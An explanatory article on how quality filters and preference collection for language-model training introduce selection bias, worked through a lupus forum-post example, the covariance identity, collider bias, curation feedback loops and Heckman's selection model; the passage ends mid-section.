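# Selection bias from quality-filtering the data that shape AI models

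## How text and judgements are selected for training

To train large language models, developers gather trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code, then usually discard most of this text with quality filters, the rules and classifiers that determine which documents stay in the training data. Later they collect judgements of the model's answers from only a few people. Selection bias arises when the material they keep differs from the material they discard in a way that changes what the model learns.

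*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes cleaning rules that remove any web page on which at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters, and any page on which 12% of lines or fewer end in punctuation. An encyclopedia article about lupus, a chronic disease of the immune system, would pass both tests if it were written in full paragraphs. A patient's forum post about her fatigue and the tablets she gave up on would fail both if she typed it on her phone in a dozen short lines without full stops. Her account would then be left out of the training data because of its line breaks and missing punctuation, whatever it had to offer about living with lupus.

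### Why developers discard text

Much of a raw web crawl is menus, advertisements, lists of keywords and gibberish, which hardly anyone wants a model to produce. Every page also takes computing time. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives safety and legal reasons for filtering: crawls contain a good deal of hate speech and sexually explicit material, and some of their contents invite privacy complaints and ownership claims. Duties to document training data are another reason to filter.

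Filtering also improves benchmark results for a given amount of computation. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on heavily filtered text that roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B in average performance across 53 tasks, with 6.6 times less computation. This advantage may depend on computation being scarce. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports small-scale experiments in which unfiltered text gave the worst results when computation was limited and the best when it was plentiful. Most developers have limited computation, though, so the case for some filtering is strong for them.

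### From the crawl to the pretraining corpus

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pool is all the text developers could use for pretraining before they filter it. For most public datasets, the pool comes from Common Crawl, an open archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007.

The pool of text is already selective before any filter runs. Common Crawl finds pages by following links from a list of starting addresses that volunteers first compiled in 2008. Ziems and colleagues note that the result is not a random sample of the internet, since it favours wikis, news sites and blogs, and leans heavily towards English. It therefore differs from the target population, meaning the people, texts or situations that the finished model is supposed to represent or serve. For example, it leaves out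 a patient who discusses her illness only in a private chat group.

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, a public dataset from the company Hugging Face, from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. They extracted the text from each page's code, then removed pages from a blocklist of adult sites, pages that a language classifier scored below 0.65 for English, and pages that broke a set of rules about length and repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained. Removing near-duplicate pages reduced this to 20 trillion, and further rules, including the two that the lupus post fails, reduced it to 15 trillion.

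Removing duplicates can make training text worse. The team first removed duplicates across all the snapshots together, working from the newest to the oldest. This left about a tenth of the text in a 2013 snapshot, and a model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on text from the discarded nine-tenths. The remaining text contained many advertisements and keyword lists, presumably because pages worth keeping online had reappeared in later snapshots and their 2013 copies had been removed as duplicates. The team switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately. It then compared the good and bad versions of the 2013 snapshot on more than fifty statistics, looked for values that were more common in the bad version, and used them to set its filtering thresholds, including the 12% punctuation rule.

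The retention rate is the share of the pool that a filter keeps. Mohri and colleagues measured it for several common filters on one Common Crawl sample of about 670 million tokens. They ran the three simple filters one at a time, so adding or multiplying those rates does not give the rate for the filters combined.

| Filter | What a page must do to stay | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | Score above a cutoff for English | 28.2% |
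| Repetition | Contain few duplicated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Contain at least two common English words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules | Pass all of the above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Pass the RefinedWeb rules, removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

### How the filters score a page

The oldest filters are simple rules. C4, an early public dataset, drops every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, every page with a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) and every page with a word from a list of obscenities. Such rules take little compute and are easy to understand, but they are imprecise. Penedo and colleagues left C4's punctuation rule out of FineWeb because, applied by itself, it removed around 30% of all tokens.

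Developers identify the language of a page with a classifier, but they use different cutoffs for its score. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists cutoffs of 0.50 for Meta's first LLaMA model, 0.65 for the RefinedWeb dataset, and 0.99 for C4, which used a different classifier. A page that mixes English with another language can pass one cutoff and fail another.

A perplexity filter measures how surprising a page is to a small language model. The CCNet pipeline, which Meta's researchers built, trains such a model on Wikipedia. The model estimates the probability of each word from the four words before it, and the page's perplexity is

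perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the page's n words. If every word had a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity would be 200. Pages above a cutoff go. With Wikipedia as the standard, as Ziems and colleagues observe, the filter mostly preserves standard American English in the third person, in a neutral and fairly formal register. The lupus post is in the first person and is not neutral at all.

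Other filters learn from examples. The developer picks a reference corpus, a body of text to treat as high quality, and trains a classifier to tell it apart from the crawl. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-3. Their reference corpus combined Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The classifier gave each crawled page a score s between 0 and 1, and the page stayed if a random number, drawn from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9, exceeded 1 − s. A page therefore had a (2 − s)^(−9) chance of staying, which is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 1 in 512 for 0. This step and the removal of duplicates cut 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, puts the discarded share at about 98.7%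 and calls the filtering extremely aggressive.

GPT-3's developers continued selecting text after filtering. They trained the model on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over, but on less than half of the filtered crawl.

One might expect a classifier of this kind to keep the pages that look most like the reference corpus. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that it does something slightly different. An ideal classifier gives a page x the score

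s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x)),

where p_ref and p_pool are the probabilities of finding such a page in the reference corpus and in the pool. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two. A page can therefore score well by being rare in the pool, even if it is not especially typical of the reference corpus. The effect showed up in training. With most of the reference corpora they tried, making the filter stricter at first improved a model's predictions on the reference corpus and then worsened them, and with two of the corpora a strict filter left the model worse at this than no filter.

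FineWeb-Edu selects pages using a language model's ratings instead of a reference corpus. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching up to grade-school level. Rating all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, ran it over the whole dataset and kept pages that scored at least 3. This removed about 91% of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, leaving 1.3 trillion, even though the dataset had already been through all the cleaning described above. They chose grade-school level because they feared the ratings would otherwise favour highly technical pages. The encyclopedia article on lupus might lose points for difficulty and still reach 3, while the forum post would probably have scored 1 or 2 if it had survived the earlier cleaning. FineWeb-Edu was still in use in 2026, when Ciarfaglia,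 Cipolla and colleagues drew on it for a new Italian and English model, described in *EngGPT2*.

DCLM-Baseline, the dataset that Li and colleagues built, again relies on a reference corpus, but an unusual one. The positive examples are instructions paired with model answers, and high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negative examples are a random sample of crawled pages that had passed the RefinedWeb rules. The team kept the top-scoring 10% of pages, and the whole process reduced a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion. They chose this reference corpus because it led to better benchmark scores than Wikipedia or an imitation of GPT-3's mixture. A forum post that explained lupus in clear paragraphs could score very well under this filter, which suggests that the choice of reference corpus matters at least as much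 as the decision to filter.

### From pretraining to preference data

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers next train it on example prompts with good answers, and then on preference data, which record which of two or more answers a person or another model judged better. They usually fit a reward model to these records. It gives each answer a score r, chosen so that the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is close to 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). They then train the language model to give answers that score highly.

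Far fewer people shape this stage. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University built its PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with 28 annotators, and that Anthropic trained a small group of contractors for an early dataset of its own. Other projects rely on volunteers, or recruit paid participants from several countries to widen the range of judgements. Some developers let a language model do the judging, which moves the decision to whoever writes the model's instructions. Recording only that answer A beat answer B also discards information about whether either answer was good.

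Researchers can still examine the pages that a filter drops, because those pages remain in the archive. But there is no record of judgements that nobody requested or that users did not bother to give. The retention rate for preference data is often impossible to state, because nobody knows the size of the pool.

### Three meanings of "quality"

In this work, "quality" refers to at least three properties: how a text reads, whether it is true, and whether its source is recorded.

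Most filters measure writing style, or something close to it. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses a readability formula that adds the number of words on a page to the number of words with three letters or fewer, then divides by the number of sentences. A high score marks a page as hard to read. The team had to set separate thresholds by subject because useful pages on science and medicine also score as difficult. The evidence for classifiers is less direct. Nait Saada and colleagues reasoned that if a filter selects generally cleaner text, training on its selection should help a model even with messy text. This held for documents they had deliberately corrupted, but not for the classifiers' selections. They concluded that the scores track similarity of style or subject. The scores also don't stand in for a careful human reader, since Li and colleagues found that human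 ratings of quality were of little help in picking out good training text.

None of the filters above checks facts against a source, and the five criteria in FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions give points for relevance, coherence and clear writing but not for truth. A fluent, well-organised page recommending a useless cure for lupus could pass every filter. Mohri and colleagues give false text that looks just like good text as an example of data that really could do harm, though they did not find large amounts of harmful text in Common Crawl.

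Documentation affects selection directly when developers set a documentation requirement, keeping an item only if its author, source, licence or method of collection is on record. A corpus limited to openly licensed text has such a requirement, as does a preference dataset limited to judgements from annotators whose age and country the developer knows. Documentation also affects selection indirectly, through the reference corpus. According to Lucy and colleagues, the filters for LLaMA and for RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, used a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references. Somebody had judged those pages fit to support a claim, but the classifier uses only their words. It therefore gives high scores to pages that sound like citable sources, whether or not anyone has cited them or knows who wrote them.

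### When the dropped items differ from the kept ones

A low retention rate does not by itself create bias. An opinion poll questions far fewer than 2% of voters, but it can still come close to the election result if the people it reaches resemble the people it misses.

Suppose a developer wants a model to describe accurately how severe fatigue gets in people with lupus, and has recorded each post's forum and year. If a filter keeps more posts from one forum than from another, but the kept and dropped posts within each forum and year report the same range of fatigue, the selection is ignorable. It depends only on recorded features, so the developer can in principle correct for it by giving more weight to the forum that lost more posts. But if the most exhausted patients write the shortest and most broken posts, the punctuation rule removes the worst cases even among posts from the same forum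 and year. This selection is non-ignorable because it still depends on fatigue severity after the recorded features are taken into account, so weighting the forums will not correct it.

Filtering with a fixed cutoff is hard to correct for, even if it counts as ignorable because it depends only on the text and its score, both of which a developer can record. No kept page has the same score as a dropped page, so there are no kept pages that can be given more weight to represent the dropped ones. GPT-3's random rule kept one in 512 pages at the bottom of the scale, which left some low-scoring pages to weight.

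## When dropping data changes what a model learns

A filter changes the average of a trait only if it is more likely, or less likely, to keep items with more of that trait. A short formula gives the size of the change.

### The covariance identity

Let f be a trait of each item in the pool. It might be a page's length, or a 1 or 0 for whether a post mentions side effects. Let s be the item's probability of staying once the filter has run. An item with s = 0.5 turns up among the kept items half as often as one that is certain to stay, so the kept average is, apart from chance variation, a weighted one:

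average of f among kept items = E[f × s] / E[s].

E stands for the average over the whole pool, which makes E[s] the retention rate. The covariance of f and s measures how far they rise and fall together, and its definition is Cov(f, s) = E[f × s] − E[f] × E[s]. Putting that into the formula gives

average of f among kept items = E[f] + Cov(f, s) / E[s].

The second term is the bias.

Survey statisticians use the same formula, with s as a person's probability of answering, for nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Bethlehem's *Working with Response Probabilities* writes the covariance as the correlation between f and s multiplied by their standard deviations, and gives the same expression for web surveys that anyone may fill in. Xiao-Li Meng later derived a closely related formula for the error in a single finished sample.

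The bias is zero if every item has the same chance of staying, or if the chances vary but don't correlate with the trait. A lower retention rate doesn't necessarily increase the bias. If a filter becomes ten times stricter with every page alike, the covariance and the retention rate both fall tenfold, and the bias stays the same. Bethlehem's warning that low response rates lead to large biases is right if the spread of the probabilities stays the same while their average falls. The bias therefore depends on the spread of s relative to its average, which Bethlehem uses to measure how unrepresentative a survey's respondents are.

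A lower retention rate raises the maximum possible bias. Bethlehem calculates that with a 60% response rate, the bias can't exceed 0.82 standard deviations of the trait. For a Dutch web survey that 170,000 of 12.8 million adults filled in, the maximum is 8.6 standard deviations. The same calculation gives about 6.8 for DCLM-Baseline, which has a retention rate of 2.1%. No real filter is likely to come near these limits, since that would take a perfect correlation between the trait and the chance of being kept. If the trait is measured as a share, the bias is also limited because a share can't exceed 100%.

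A filter may unintentionally select for a correlated trait. Nait Saada and colleagues trained a classifier with OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and model answers, as its reference corpus, and found that the classifier's scores depended on document length. Removing the long documents from OpenOrca did not remove this dependence, which disappeared only when they also matched the lengths of the negative examples.

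Calculating the bias requires the trait's value for the dropped items too. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, point out that nonresponse makes the covariance hard to estimate. Developers have the same problem with judgements that users never gave, but not with dropped web pages, which they can still examine.

### A pool of 1,000 documents

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 documents about living with lupus. Hospitals, universities and other well-documented institutions wrote 600 of them, and 70% of these describe the fatigue as manageable. Patients and other writers wrote the remaining 400, and 20% of these do. Across the whole pool, 500 documents (420 + 80), or 50%, describe the fatigue as manageable.

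A filter keeps 50% of the institutional documents and 10% of the others, whatever they say about fatigue. That leaves 300 institutional documents, of which 210 call the fatigue manageable, and 40 others, of which 8 do. The average among the kept documents is 218 / 340 = 0.64, up from 0.50 before filtering. The identity gives the same increase. E[f × s] is 0.218 and E[s] is 0.34, so the covariance is 0.218 − 0.50 × 0.34 = 0.048, and dividing by 0.34 gives a bias of 0.14.

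Reweighting removes this bias. Each kept institutional document gets a weight of 2, because the filter kept half of that group, and each of the others gets a weight of 10, because it kept a tenth of theirs. The average returns to 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50. The developer only needs to know which group each kept document belongs to and how large each group was in the pool.

Now suppose the filter also favours posts in the second group that call the fatigue manageable, perhaps because the most exhausted patients write the posts that fail its tests. It still keeps 40 of the 400, but 16 of those 40 call the fatigue manageable, which is 40% instead of 20%. The raw average is 226 / 340 = 0.66. Reweighting by group gives 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.58.

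The developer could not detect the remaining error of 0.08 from the kept documents alone. The group sizes and weights are right, and a different pool, in which 40% of the second group called the fatigue manageable and the filter was neutral within the group, would have produced the same 340 documents. To tell the two pools apart, the developer would have to read some of the 360 posts that the filter dropped from the second group. In the first pool, 64 of the 360 (18%) call the fatigue manageable, compared with 144 (40%) in the second.

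Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, use this kind of ambiguity in a proof. They construct two populations that differ in how often an outcome y follows a feature x but look identical after selection, so no estimator can tell them apart, however much selected data it has. Their first theorem states that selected data alone are enough to recover the true probability of y given x if and only if selection is independent of y once x is known. Their second theorem, for cases where outside data are available, justifies the successful reweighting above. It shows that one may average over recorded groups, using their true shares, if selection is ignorable given those groups.

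Researchers usually have to assume that condition holds. Most survey adjustments rely on it, but it is false in many practical situations, according to *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics paper by Sverchkov. The economist James Heckman's 1979 method allows for selection on unrecorded causes, but it assumes a particular statistical form for the data.

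### What follows a context, and what a model does by default

A language model complicates the picture because it doesn't learn one average. It learns how probable each continuation y is after a given context x. For a model that matches its training data perfectly, filtering changes that probability to

P(y | x, kept) = P(y | x) × E[s | x, y] / E[s | x].

The fraction is the retention rate of texts in which y follows x divided by the retention rate of all texts containing x. If filtering depends only on the context x, the fraction is 1 and the filter doesn't change the model's prediction for that context.

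Suppose the opening words of each lupus document show whether it comes from a hospital or a patient. After the first filter, which selects on the group alone, a model that continues a patient's post will call the fatigue manageable 20% of the time, exactly as in the pool. But if the prompt gives no hint of the writer, the model averages over the writers in its training data. Because 300 of the 340 documents are institutional, it will call the fatigue manageable 64% of the time, up from 50%. The second filter selects on the answer itself, so it also distorts the prediction for patients.

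| Share calling the fatigue manageable | Whole pool | Filter selects on group only | Filter also favours the trait in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt shows an institution is writing | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Prompt shows a patient or other writer | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Prompt gives no hint of the writer | 50% | 64% | 66% |
| No hint, after reweighting by group | – | 50% | 58% |

A filter that selects on context preserves the model's conditional predictions only for contexts that still have examples. The model's 20% estimate for patients now comes from 8 of 40 documents instead of 80 of 400, and a sample of 40 could easily have given 14% or 26%. If the filter had dropped all 400, the model's predictions of how patients write about fatigue would have had to come from what hospitals write, with no patient documents to correct them.

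The model also needs enough capacity to keep the contexts apart. Mohri and colleagues hypothesise that language models are highly resistant to changes in which contexts they see, but that changes in what follows a context can do harm. For example, they expect that a model trained on enough pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn that it is. They tested the first part of the hypothesis by adding documents with shuffled words to an ordinary sample of web text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on normal text whatever amount they added. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except at the largest amount, eight times the size of the original sample. In that case, training stopped before the model had caught up.

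The exception in their results is the first token of a document, where the 330-million-parameter model lost the advantage that shuffled text had given it, because no earlier words could show whether the document was shuffled. Mohri and colleagues do not expect larger models to behave differently, and they consider the loss unimportant because most uses involve more than a few tokens. That conclusion seems premature for traits of the writer. A long prompt about lupus can still leave it unclear whether a doctor or a patient is supposed to be speaking, and the model then has as little information on that point as it has at the first token.

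Real filters rarely select on context alone. A quality classifier scores the whole page, and every word on it both continues the words before it and provides context for the words after it. A blocklist of websites comes closer to selecting on context alone, provided the text makes clear what kind of site it came from.

*How to be fair?* (2024) proves that if a person's chance of staying in the data depends only on their group and outcome, selection multiplies the odds of the outcome within each group by the retention rate for people with the outcome divided by the rate for people without it. In the second version of the lupus example, the filter keeps 16 of the 80 patient posts that call the fatigue manageable (20%) and 24 of the 320 that don't (7.5%). The ratio of these rates is 2.67, so the odds that a post calls the fatigue manageable rise from 1:4 to 2:3.

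Comparisons between groups can remain accurate despite this filtering. If the filter applied the same factor of 2.67 to the institutional documents, the optimistic share of them would rise from 70% to 86%. Both groups' shares would then be wrong, but the odds of optimism for institutions would still be 9.3 times the odds for patients, as in the pool. Bareinboim and colleagues note that this odds ratio is recoverable when selection depends on the outcome alone. A model trained on such data could correctly learn that hospitals sound more optimistic than patients but still be wrong about how optimistic each group is.

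Some filters are meant to select data by the answer it gives. A developer who wants a model to state facts has good reason to drop pages that get them wrong, though the gain may be small. When Mohri and colleagues had a language model check web pages against exam questions in medical genetics, they found an average of 2.8 pages per question that supported the right answer and 0.23 that contradicted it. The same kind of selection causes bias when the goal is to learn how tired patients are and the filter selects patients by how tired they say they are.

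### Associations that selection creates

Filters can also create associations between traits that are unrelated in the pool, which is called collider bias. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, explain it with two coins tossed independently and a bell that rings whenever at least one lands heads. Someone who hears the bell and sees that one coin landed tails knows that the other landed heads.

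The same can happen with text. In a pool of 400 forum posts, suppose half are polished and half give technical details such as drug names and doses. The two traits are independent, so there are 100 posts with each combination. A filter using a quality score that rewards both traits keeps 90% of posts with both, 50% of posts with one and 10% of posts with neither. Of the posts that remain, 90 of the 140 polished ones (64%) give technical details, compared with 50 of the 60 clumsy ones (83%). A model trained on these posts would learn that clumsy writing is a sign of technical content, which was not true of the original pool.

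The association depends on how the filter combines the traits. If separate rules tested for polish and detail, and each passed a fixed share of posts regardless of the other trait, the retention rates would multiply and the traits would remain independent. The association arises when strength in one trait can make up for weakness in the other. FineWeb-Edu's ratings allow such trade-offs because they add up points for several criteria before a cutoff is applied. The scoring method alone doesn't show whether this has produced false associations in its text.

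Munafò and colleagues found what looks like a real case in a British study of parents and children. Among 7,046 mothers, a genetic score for smoking had almost no association with having a university degree. They then looked at a sub-study of mothers who had given DNA samples on two occasions, years apart. Smokers were less likely to be in it, and graduates were more likely. Among the 791 sub-study mothers with the necessary data, each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with 20% higher odds of having a degree, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 41%.

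Their simulations suggest that such false associations are often small but can look very certain. They modelled 9 million people, of whom about 500,000 took part in a study. Even under the strongest selection they tried, the false association was only 0.008 standard deviations, but the sample was so large that all 100 simulated studies ruled out the true value of zero. Training corpora are far larger, so a model has ample data to learn such weak associations.

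In *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, McMilin (2022) looks for such associations in language models and gives an example. Guessing the sex of a random person born in 1801 is about a coin toss, but if the person has a Wikipedia page, a man is the better guess. Birth year and sex are unrelated at birth, but both affect who becomes well known enough for a biography. As with the forum posts, the association depends on how the two combine. If women had faced the same disadvantage in every century, they would make up the same minority share of Wikipedia biographies for every birth year, and birth year would not help predict sex.

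McMilin's *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) tested two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for this by giving them sentences that say only that somebody was a child, a teenager or an adult in a certain year or country, with a blank for the pronoun. The probability the models gave to female pronouns rose with the year, with a correlation above 0.75. The first experiments also included the names of Reddit forums. RoBERTa, whose training data included pages that Reddit users had linked to, associated the names with gender five to ten times as strongly as BERT, whose data did not. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the training data, but it is weak evidence because the two models differ in other ways and many forum names are not gender-neutral.

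The association between dates and pronouns appears mainly where the context leaves the answer open, which is also where a model's default behaviour matters. McMilin (2022), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, added dates to sentences about a doctor and another person. When the other person was "the man" and the pronoun clearly referred to him, changing the date moved the larger RoBERTa model's pronoun probabilities by 0.1 percentage points. With "the patient" in place of "the man", the same change moved them by 9.3 points. The later version of the paper covers models up to GPT-4 Turbo Preview, an OpenAI model from early 2024. Model size made little difference across a thousandfold range, while training on example answers and human preferences seemed to matter more.

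These results are consistent with McMilin's explanation but do not prove it. She inferred the selection process from general knowledge of Wikipedia and Reddit, and did not retrain any model on data without the selection. History and Wikipedia's editors produced that selection. A quality filter that uses Wikipedia as its reference corpus might strengthen the association, but she did not test this.

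### Filtering more than once

Of the 1,000 original documents, 60% were by institutional writers and 40% by others. After one round of filtering, 300 institutional documents and 40 others remain, a ratio of about 88:12. If a second round again keeps 50% of the institutional documents and 10% of the others, 150 and 4 remain, or about 97:3. Each round multiplies the odds that a document is institutional by five, from 1.5 to 7.5 to 37.5.

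A filter's preference compounds when later filters share it but make fresh decisions, or when a model trained on the kept text writes new documents that then go through the filter. The second route has become realistic as AI-generated text and images have spread across the web. Running an identical filter with a fixed cutoff twice over the same files would not compound the preference, because everything that passed the first time would pass again.

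Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse that loop. Their starting point is image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt. Users choose a favourite to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects only the enlarged ones. In the paper's model, a user chooses among K samples, picking each sample x with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is a reward that stands for how much people like it. The next model trains on the chosen samples. When K is very large, its distribution is

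p_next(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)].

This is the filtering formula with exp(r) in place of s, so the covariance identity applies. If the trait f is exp(r) itself, the covariance is a variance, and each round raises the average of exp(r) by Var(exp(r)) / E[exp(r)], which is never negative. Ferbach and colleagues prove a version for any number of choices above one, with a lower bound on the gain that is also proportional to the variance. The average keeps rising until all the remaining samples have the same reward.

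They also show that t rounds of curation with a very large K give the same distribution as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a model to score well on a reward model. That method includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which here has strength 1/t. So people who post their favourite pictures online are training the next model towards their own taste, even if no developer fits a reward model to their choices.

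In the limit, the model produces only the samples with the highest reward, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. Every lupus document would sound institutional, and 70% would call the fatigue manageable, the same share as among the institutional documents at the start. The theorem assumes that each model reproduces its training distribution perfectly, which no real model does. The change is also slower when there are only a few samples to choose from, since a choice among four can at most quadruple the probability of any sample in one round.

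Adding original data in each round limits the drift. If half of each round's training documents came from the original pool and half from the latest model's filtered output, the institutional share would level off at about 77%. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. With a choice among four samples, the bound applies as long as curated output makes up less than a quarter of the training data. The preference still raises the average reward above its starting level, but only by a limited amount.

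Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 pictures and a simulated curator kept 2,500. When the curator preferred aeroplanes, the model eventually produced almost nothing but aeroplanes. In another test, the curator preferred the pictures an image classifier was most confident about, whatever their class. The class proportions still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training pictures were real, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

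Real data give less protection against an attacker who tries to steer the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reproduced the drift towards aeroplanes with honest curators, then had an attacker corrupt some of the choices. A limited amount of real data did not undo the attack's effect.

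## Heckman's selection model applied to a training-data filter

Reweighting by group left an error of 0.08 in the second lupus example because the filter also selected on what patients said about their fatigue. Economists have the same problem with wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. James Heckman solved it by modeling the selection and the outcome together.

### The wage example

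In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977, published in *Econometrica* in 1979), Heckman studied the wages of married women. In his model, a woman takes a job if the wage she could earn exceeds the lowest wage she would accept, so the women with recorded wages are not a random sample. Having young children affects whether a woman works. It could also appear to affect the wage an employer would offer her, even if it didn't, because mothers who work despite having young children may differ from other working women in ways the survey doesn't record.

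The model has two equations:

outcome: y = xβ + ε

selection: y is observed if wγ + u > 0.

Here y is the logarithm of a woman's hourly wage, and xβ is the part predicted by recorded features such as schooling and experience. The error ε covers everything else that affects her wage. The term wγ is the part of her tendency to work predicted by recorded features, including her number of young children, and u covers everything else. Heckman assumes that ε and u are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The standard deviation of ε is σ, and that of u is set to 1. If ρ is zero, the unrecorded influences on working are unrelated to those on wages, and an ordinary regression on working women gives the right β.

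Heckman fitted the model to a survey of 1,735 women aged 30 to 44, of whom 812 had worked in 1966. He found little evidence of selection bias in the wage equation but strong evidence of it in the equation for hours worked.

### From wages to documents

Suppose a developer collects patients' posts about lupus and keeps only those whose author, date and licence are on record. The trait of interest is how manageable a post makes the fatigue sound, scored from 0 to 10.

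| Term | Heckman's wage example | The lupus posts |
|---|---|---|
| y | Logarithm of the hourly wage | How manageable the fatigue sounds |
| x | Schooling, work experience | Forum, year |
| Selection | The woman has a job | The post is documented well enough to keep |
| w | Schooling, young children, husband's wage | Forum, year, the forum's software |
| u | Unrecorded reasons for working | Unrecorded reasons for good documentation |
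| ρ | Whether those reasons go with higher wages | Whether those reasons go with milder fatigue |

A patient with the energy to fill in her profile and choose a licence may well be less exhausted than one who doesn't, which would make ρ positive. But the sickest patients could also document their writing most carefully, which would make ρ negative. Heckman did not assume a sign for wages either, noting that women who work are not necessarily more productive than those who don't.

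The method requires some information about the dropped items. Heckman calls a sample censored if it can be used to estimate each item's chance of being observed, and truncated if it can't. A developer who has stored the features of every post in the pool has a censored sample. Someone who downloads only the finished dataset has a truncated one, and needs outside information about retention rates to apply the method.

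### How large the shift is

Because ε and u are jointly normal, the expected value of ε for a given u is ρσu. The average of ε among the kept posts is therefore ρσ times their average u. Write a for a post's value of wγ. The post stays if u exceeds −a, and the average of a standard normal variable above −a is

λ = φ(a) / Φ(a),

where φ(a) is the height of the bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the area under it to the left of a. That area is also the retention rate for posts with this value of a. The ratio λ is the inverse Mills ratio, and the average trait among kept posts is

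average of y = xβ + ρσλ.

The last term is the bias, a special case of the covariance identity. Under these assumptions, the covariance between the trait and being kept is ρσφ(a), and dividing it by the retention rate gives ρσλ.

If all posts have the same recorded features, the retention rate and ρ are enough to calculate how many standard deviations the filter shifts the trait's mean.

| Retention rate | λ | Shift if ρ = 0.1 | Shift if ρ = 0.3 | Shift if ρ = 0.6 |
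|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 8% | 1.86 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| 2.1% | 2.40 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.44 |

If ρ is 0.3 and the filter keeps 2.1% of posts, about 77% of the kept posts would make the fatigue sound more manageable than the average post in the pool does, compared with 50% of the whole pool.

The two lower retention rates match published ones. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) describes a Portuguese language model trained on the roughly 10 billion tokens, out of 120 billion, that scored above a cutoff for educational or scientific content. Mohri and colleagues measured a rate of 2.1% for DCLM-Baseline. The values of ρ are assumed rather than estimated from either dataset, so the table illustrates how sensitive the shift is to ρ and the retention rate, not how large it is for real filters.

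In the table, ρ stays fixed as the retention rate falls. This represents a developer who raises the cutoff on the same score, not one who discards more posts at random.

### The two-step estimator

In practice the developer doesn't know ρ and has to estimate it. Heckman's estimator does this in two steps:

1. Fit a probit model, which predicts from w whether each item in the pool stayed, and use it to calculate λ for every kept item.
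2. Regress y on x and λ among the kept items. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the coefficients on x estimate β without the selection bias.

To predict the trait for the whole pool, the developer then uses xβ without the λ term. The usual formula for standard errors needs a correction in the second step.

Suppose half the patients use forum software that records most licences automatically, and half use software that rarely does. The two groups are otherwise alike. The filter keeps 80% of posts from the first group and 20% from the second, so λ is 0.35 for the first and 1.40 for the second. The kept posts average 5.21 on the 0–10 scale in the first group and 5.84 in the second. Since the patients are alike, the gap of 0.63 must come from selection. Dividing this gap by the difference in λ estimates ρσ as 0.63 / 1.05 = 0.6. The pool average is then 5.21 − 0.6 × 0.35 = 5.0.

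The uncorrected average of the kept posts is 5.34. Reweighting the groups to their true sizes would worsen the estimate to 5.52, because it gives more weight to the group the filter selected from most harshly.

The calculation works because the software affects whether a post stays but not how tired its writer is. Econometricians call the assumption that such a variable has no direct effect on the outcome an exclusion restriction. Without one, w contains the same features as x, and λ is a curved function of them. The regression can then separate λ from the direct effect of those features only by λ's curvature, which is slight in the middle of the range. At retention rates of 30% and 70%, λ is 1.16 and 0.50. A straight line between those points would give 0.83 at a 50% rate, where the true value is 0.80. The estimate of ρ would depend on differences of about 0.03.

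### Looking for an exclusion variable in text

A suitable variable must be unrelated to the trait. It must also change the retention rate by changing how strict the filter is, as the forum software did, rather than by removing items at random. The following candidates are hypothetical, and no published work appears to use any of them for training text.

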